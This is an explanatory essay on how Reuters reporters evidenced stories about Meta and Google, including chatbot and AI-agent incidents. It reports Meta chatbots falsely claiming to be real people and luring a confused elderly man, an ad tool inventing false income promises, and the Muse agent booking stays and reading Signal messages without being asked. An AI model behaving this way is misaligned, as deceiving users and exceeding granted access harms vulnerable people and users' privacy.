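Two senators asked American regulators to investigate, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands cited the reporting in a lawsuit against Meta. In 2026 Horwitz and Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. The citation praised "inventive and revelatory reporting" on Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation". The winning entry included the advertising series and the chatbot stories.

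### Google's changes to its scientists' papers

In December 2020, nearly five years before the chatbot story, Dastin and Paresh Dave used documents to report that Google had introduced an extra review for research papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they worked on subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's services.

The Reuters story, which one client ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), is unusually clear about how the reporters learned each fact. They had seen a draft paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what to show people on services such as YouTube. They had not seen a senior manager's message telling the paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but someone had read it to them. They could not determine the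 date of an internal web page about the policy, but three employees told them the policy began in June.

Their best evidence was a comparison that readers could partly repeat. In the draft, the authors warned that recommendation systems could promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results". In the published paper, they wrote that such systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed every reference to Google products. Papers often change during review for good reasons, so the comparison alone does not prove that the manager caused the changes, but together with the manager's message it makes that the most likely explanation.

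The original headline, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), made a manager's message about a single paper look like a general order. Dave and Dastin's story also quoted the manager saying that the paper's authors should not "hide from the real challenges". They had other grounds for a wider claim, because they had found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, also criticised the interference under her own name. Google declined to comment.

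### Project OT

Katie Paul's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (26 August 2026) described Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, a plan to have AI agents do much of the daily work of thousands of Meta's employees. She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people, according to a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026).

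Paul's most striking figure, that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, came from two people. The timetable, with one wave of cuts in May and another in November, came from planning documents. In another document, a human resources executive projected that the layoffs would match or exceed Meta's cuts of about 25% three years earlier. Retellings soon mixed up these sources. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, for example, attributed the 60% to planning documents.

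Meta then confirmed the 60% figure for certain teams, which made the attribution less important. It described the project as a "scenario planning exercise" and said "it was never assumed" that it would carry out every scenario, according to Outlook Business. It also said the scenarios always included moving people to other jobs, and it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. It would not name the teams.

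That is a reasonable defence, since companies routinely work out the consequences of plans they never adopt. But Meta did carry out part of this one, laying off 10% of its staff on 20 May. Paul had seen a document recording that, only hours before those layoffs, the company called off planning for a further round in November. Meta was therefore still preparing that round in May, though its intended size is unknown.

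Some readers mistook a scenario for a decision. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, summarised the story as saying that Meta's leadership had "decided to slash team sizes by 60%", which Paul had not reported. Klaric also guessed that Meta had planned to lay off 30–40% of the whole company, which Paul had not reported either.

She could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Staff were in revolt, and the company was disappointed with the technology. In an internal post, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that code changes to internal systems had risen 220% in a year, while new or improved features reaching users had risen only 36%, according to TechSpot. Many companies would be pleased with a 36% rise, so whether it was a failure depends on what Meta's executives had expected.

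Reuters itself probably contributed to the employee revolt that Paul later described. In March it had reported that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its staff. Meta called the report "speculative", but it alarmed employees.

### Who chooses the pages

A genuine document can show that someone at the company wrote certain words, and usually who wrote them and when, but not whether colleagues followed or even read them. The documents on scams included briefing notes prepared for Zuckerberg, and neither Reuters nor Meta's spokesman could determine whether he had received them.

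Leaked files depend first on what the leaker chose to collect, and Haugen was already troubled by Facebook's effects when she collected hers. Safety teams are also likely to be overrepresented in leaked material, because their job is to write about what is going wrong. Some of them are arguing for a bigger budget, which gives them a reason to describe the problem at its worst. These biases are less of a concern with Horwitz's scam documents than with Haugen's files, since he obtained them from multiple sources and they were written by staff in finance, legal and public policy as well as safety.

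Then the reporter chooses perhaps twenty passages from hundreds of pages. How much this selection matters depends on the claim. One passage is enough to show that Meta's rules allowed romantic conversations with children, even if the rules elsewhere were sensible. But a reporter who concludes that Meta generally put revenue ahead of safety needs a fair sample of its decisions, and readers cannot tell whether they have been given one. Clegg's and Stone's complaints are strongest against broad conclusions like this.

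But Meta, unlike its critics, has the rest of the documents and could publish whatever Reuters left out. It has good reasons to keep some of them private. Horwitz reported, for instance, that Meta's systems banned advertisers only when they were at least 95% certain of fraud. More detail of that kind would help scammers stay below the threshold, but a corrected estimate of how much the company earned from scams would not.

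## Stories the reporters tested or reconstructed themselves

A reporter can get evidence without a leaker by collecting the records of one person's case or by testing a product. Horwitz did both in 2025. In November 2026, Paul ran a test to check something Meta employees had described in internal posts.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had to stop working after a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. On 25 March he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York, who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a chatbot Meta had created and ran on Facebook Messenger. His wife, Linda, told him he no longer knew anyone in the city, and suspected someone was luring him there to rob him. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

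Horwitz's account, which the Pulitzer Prizes republished in full, combines several kinds of evidence:

- Linda and their daughter Julie, both named, described his health and how they tried to keep him at home. Linda even hid his phone.
- The family gave Reuters the transcript of all his conversations with the chatbot, about a thousand words long.
- A tracking device in his jacket recorded that he travelled about two miles, stopped by a university car park a little after 9:15 p.m., and was then at a hospital.
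- The death certificate gave the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

The transcript is the best of this evidence because it preserves the chatbot's own words. Wongbandue told the chatbot he had suffered a stroke and was confused. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it answered "I'm REAL". It then gave him a New York address with a door code and asked whether to expect a kiss.

Some details in the transcript are more favourable to Meta, and Horwitz reported those too. The chat had a notice at the top that AI generated the messages, although the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared under the chatbot's name, but its picture had beside it the blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Wongbandue was also the first to mention a visit. When the chatbot later offered to come to New Jersey, he suggested going to see it instead. The chatbot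 encouraged a plan that was partly his and supplied the false information that made it seem possible.

A transcript shows that Meta's chatbot told a confused man it was a real woman and invited him to her home. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. They still flirted, often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real. Big sis Billie proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. These chats showed that the behaviour wasn't limited to one conversation, though how often it happened remains unknown. Meta's internal rulebook didn't restrict the claims to be real or the invitations.

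It is harder to say how far the chatbot caused the death. Wongbandue would almost certainly not have been near that car park without the invitation. But he was hurrying in the dark with a suitcase, in poor health, and Horwitz quotes nobody who saw him fall. The death certificate established what injured him but didn't explain why he fell. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, both have entries on the case, but neither entry is a second investigation. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), which is partly AI-generated, goes further than the evidence allows by calling the death a "direct consequence" of the chatbot's outputs and its interaction with him. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists only one report for the case.

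Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It said only that Big sis Billie "is not Kendall Jenner", the celebrity whose likeness it had used for an earlier version. The refusal proves little, because companies have legal reasons not to discuss a death. But Meta ran both the chatbot and Messenger, so it was well placed to challenge the transcript if the family had altered it.

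### The celebrity chatbots

Later in August 2025, Horwitz reported on Meta chatbots that imitated Taylor Swift and other celebrities without their permission. Reuters had tested the chatbots for several weeks, according to its story in the Taipei Times (2025). They "often insisted" that they were the real stars and routinely made sexual advances. When a tester asked for a picture of the 16-year-old actor Walker Scobell at the beach, one chatbot produced a lifelike shirtless image.

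Users had made many of the celebrity chatbots with Meta's tools, but a product lead in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly allowed unauthorized celebrity AI chatbots on its services*. Testing a range of chatbots for several weeks gives better evidence of a pattern than one man's messages, but "often" could mean a third of conversations or nearly all of them.

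Meta blamed enforcement failures and deleted about a dozen of the chatbots before the story came out, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*.

### An offer of 10% a week

Horwitz's documents on scam advertising showed that Meta tolerated a lot of fraud from advertisers who bought space through Chinese agencies. In November 2025 he tried buying ad space himself. He set up a flimsy website and Facebook pages for "Jeff Horwitz Research", and made ads in which cash and cryptocurrency rained down on a man at his computer. In the ads, he asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, a rate that would turn $100 into about $14,200 in a year.

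Three agencies agreed to help. Meta had certified two of them, Bluefocus in Vietnam and Green Orange in Hong Kong, as "Badged Partners". The third, Uproas in Estonia, openly marketed access to protected advertising accounts. All three asked Horwitz whether he intended to follow Meta's rules. When he said he didn't and showed them his wording, they charged him a slightly higher commission. Each set up an account for him within hours of his payment, for $30 or less.

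The protected accounts belong to large Chinese agencies. When Meta's software flags an ad from one of them, the ad keeps running until a person has reviewed it. The software often removes an ordinary advertiser's flagged ad immediately, as Horwitz confirmed in an early test. That gave him a rough, uncontrolled comparison.

Meta's systems began approving the ads within 20 minutes. According to the statistics Meta gave Horwitz as the advertiser, more than 20,000 users saw them in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. The ads drew well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries in four days.

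Meta's AI feature Advantage+ surprised Horwitz by proposing ten variants of his ad, some with AI-generated people. One included the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a false promise of "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz's original ad had only asked a question. He rejected the variants because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rule against false statements, so the test doesn't show whether Meta would have published them.

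The test also can't show what share of agencies would accept a scam, because Horwitz went looking for willing ones. But he found Bluefocus within minutes, in Meta's directory of "trusted experts". Bluefocus told Reuters that it didn't run banned ads. A day later, someone using its official WhatsApp account offered Horwitz $500 to help create fake American accounts.

Stone, Meta's spokesman, said company policy barred its Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers, and that Meta was reviewing the badge programme. In his published replies, he did not dispute that the ads had run.

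### Deceiving the public for a story

As precautions, Horwitz gave the agencies his real name, had lawyers clear the ads, and took nobody's money. He told everyone who wrote to him that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

One of those who wrote in was a man in Gastonia, North Carolina, who had seen the ad while "up all night looking for work". His case is the best argument against the test, because he had not agreed to take part and a journalist had briefly given him false hope about money he probably needed. Thousands of others saw the ad without writing in, so Horwitz could not reply to them. A second ad explaining the test might have reached some.

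The agencies have less cause for complaint, since Horwitz told them he wanted to run banned ads. But he does not report telling them at the outset that he was a journalist, and he invented a business, "Jeff Horwitz Research", to look like an advertiser. Doing so is at best close to the limit of what Reuters' rule against posing allows.

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, advises reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones won't yield information vital to the public. Horwitz didn't need a test to prove that the abuse existed, because he already had documents describing it. But he couldn't learn from them whether a stranger could still get such an ad published that November, or that Meta's AI would make it more deceptive. A consultant for Propellerfish, a London firm that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, had also worked undercover, posing as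 a customer to question a specialist in placing ads. The consultant deceived someone in the trade, but no one looking for work.

Horwitz had to leave the ads up for a while to find out whether anyone at Meta would remove them, because human review of a protected account can take days. Stopping them as soon as they appeared would have exposed fewer people. The test was defensible because it needed that time and nobody lost money, but it would have been easier to defend with a smaller audience.

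Testing a chatbot raises far less of a problem, because the reporter's pretence doesn't mislead a member of the public.

### Muse and the Signal messages

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, in September 2026, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which employees described things Muse had done without being asked. One employee was using Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing when it gave him the balances of two bank and brokerage accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the accounts were someone else's. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

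A third got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps".

Many of the posts came from a group where staff report faults, so they are a poor guide to how often Muse malfunctions. Employees also use different versions of Muse from the public, as Meta told Ma (2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). Paul therefore needed to find out whether the Signal problem existed outside the company.

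She gave a description of the post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to repeat what the employee had seen. The testers told Muse to read Signal messages on different devices:

| Device | Result |
|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse took the text from the phone's notifications |
| Mac | Muse combined Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools to read the messages |
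| iPhone | The requests failed |

In the two successful tests, Muse bypassed the "Connector", Meta's tool for linking apps to the agent, and used permissions from its initial setup. It didn't have to break Signal's encryption, because that protects messages as they travel between devices, and the phone has to display them as ordinary text once they arrive.

The tests confirmed that Muse could access Signal messages, which makes the employee's account much more credible. They did not reproduce the surprise reminder she described, because the testers asked Muse to read the messages, while she said it had brought hers up unprompted.

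Signal also had an interest in the result. It competes with Meta's WhatsApp, and a year earlier its president, Meredith Whittaker, had warned that an agent's access to Signal messages was "an attack vector", according to Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025). Whittaker also co-founded the AI Now Institute, so the two partners were not independent of each other. This would be a serious weakness if Meta had denied that the access was possible.

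Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, defended Muse's access to other apps, saying it came only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Meta told Ma that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm their choice a second time. But one employee had written that Muse had the Android permission by default, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's account. Even if Meta is right, someone who lets an assistant see notifications may not realise that these include private messages.

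Roberts called Reuters' examples "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or text the AI had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. This would fit what an engineer on Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues in early November. He said built-in prompts pushed Muse to engage users between sessions, and it seemed to be inventing messages in response. He wrote that these messages tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security.

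Hallucination is a plausible explanation for the bank balances, since language models can easily invent a figure that is exact to the cent. But Reuters could not determine whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. Ma wrote that the stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but did not say who had confirmed it. Hallucination doesn't explain the Signal results, because Muse retrieved real messages in the tests.

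### Small samples and tests that expire

These samples are all too small to estimate a rate, but sample size matters more for some findings than others. If Muse can read notifications on one Android phone, it can probably do so on others with the same settings. Advertising agencies differ much more, so three are too few to generalize from. Wongbandue's confusion made him unusually vulnerable, so his case is weak evidence of what a typical user would do after the same conversation.

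Meta had a chance to answer all three stories before publication. A company can check a reporter's test more easily than a claim from an anonymous source, because it can look up the advertising accounts or try the same request on the same kind of phone. It can also change the product before the story runs. Shortly before the advertising story appeared, Meta deleted the partner directory in which Horwitz had found two of his agencies, so readers could no longer repeat his search.

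Paul's Mac test was out of date almost immediately. Apple changed its operating system the same week to give people more control over agents, after a columnist at Inc. Magazine accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac. Signal introduced screenshot blocks two days after her story, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), but these may not stop an agent from reading notifications on Android. Getting a different result from the Mac test on updated software would not show that Paul was wrong.
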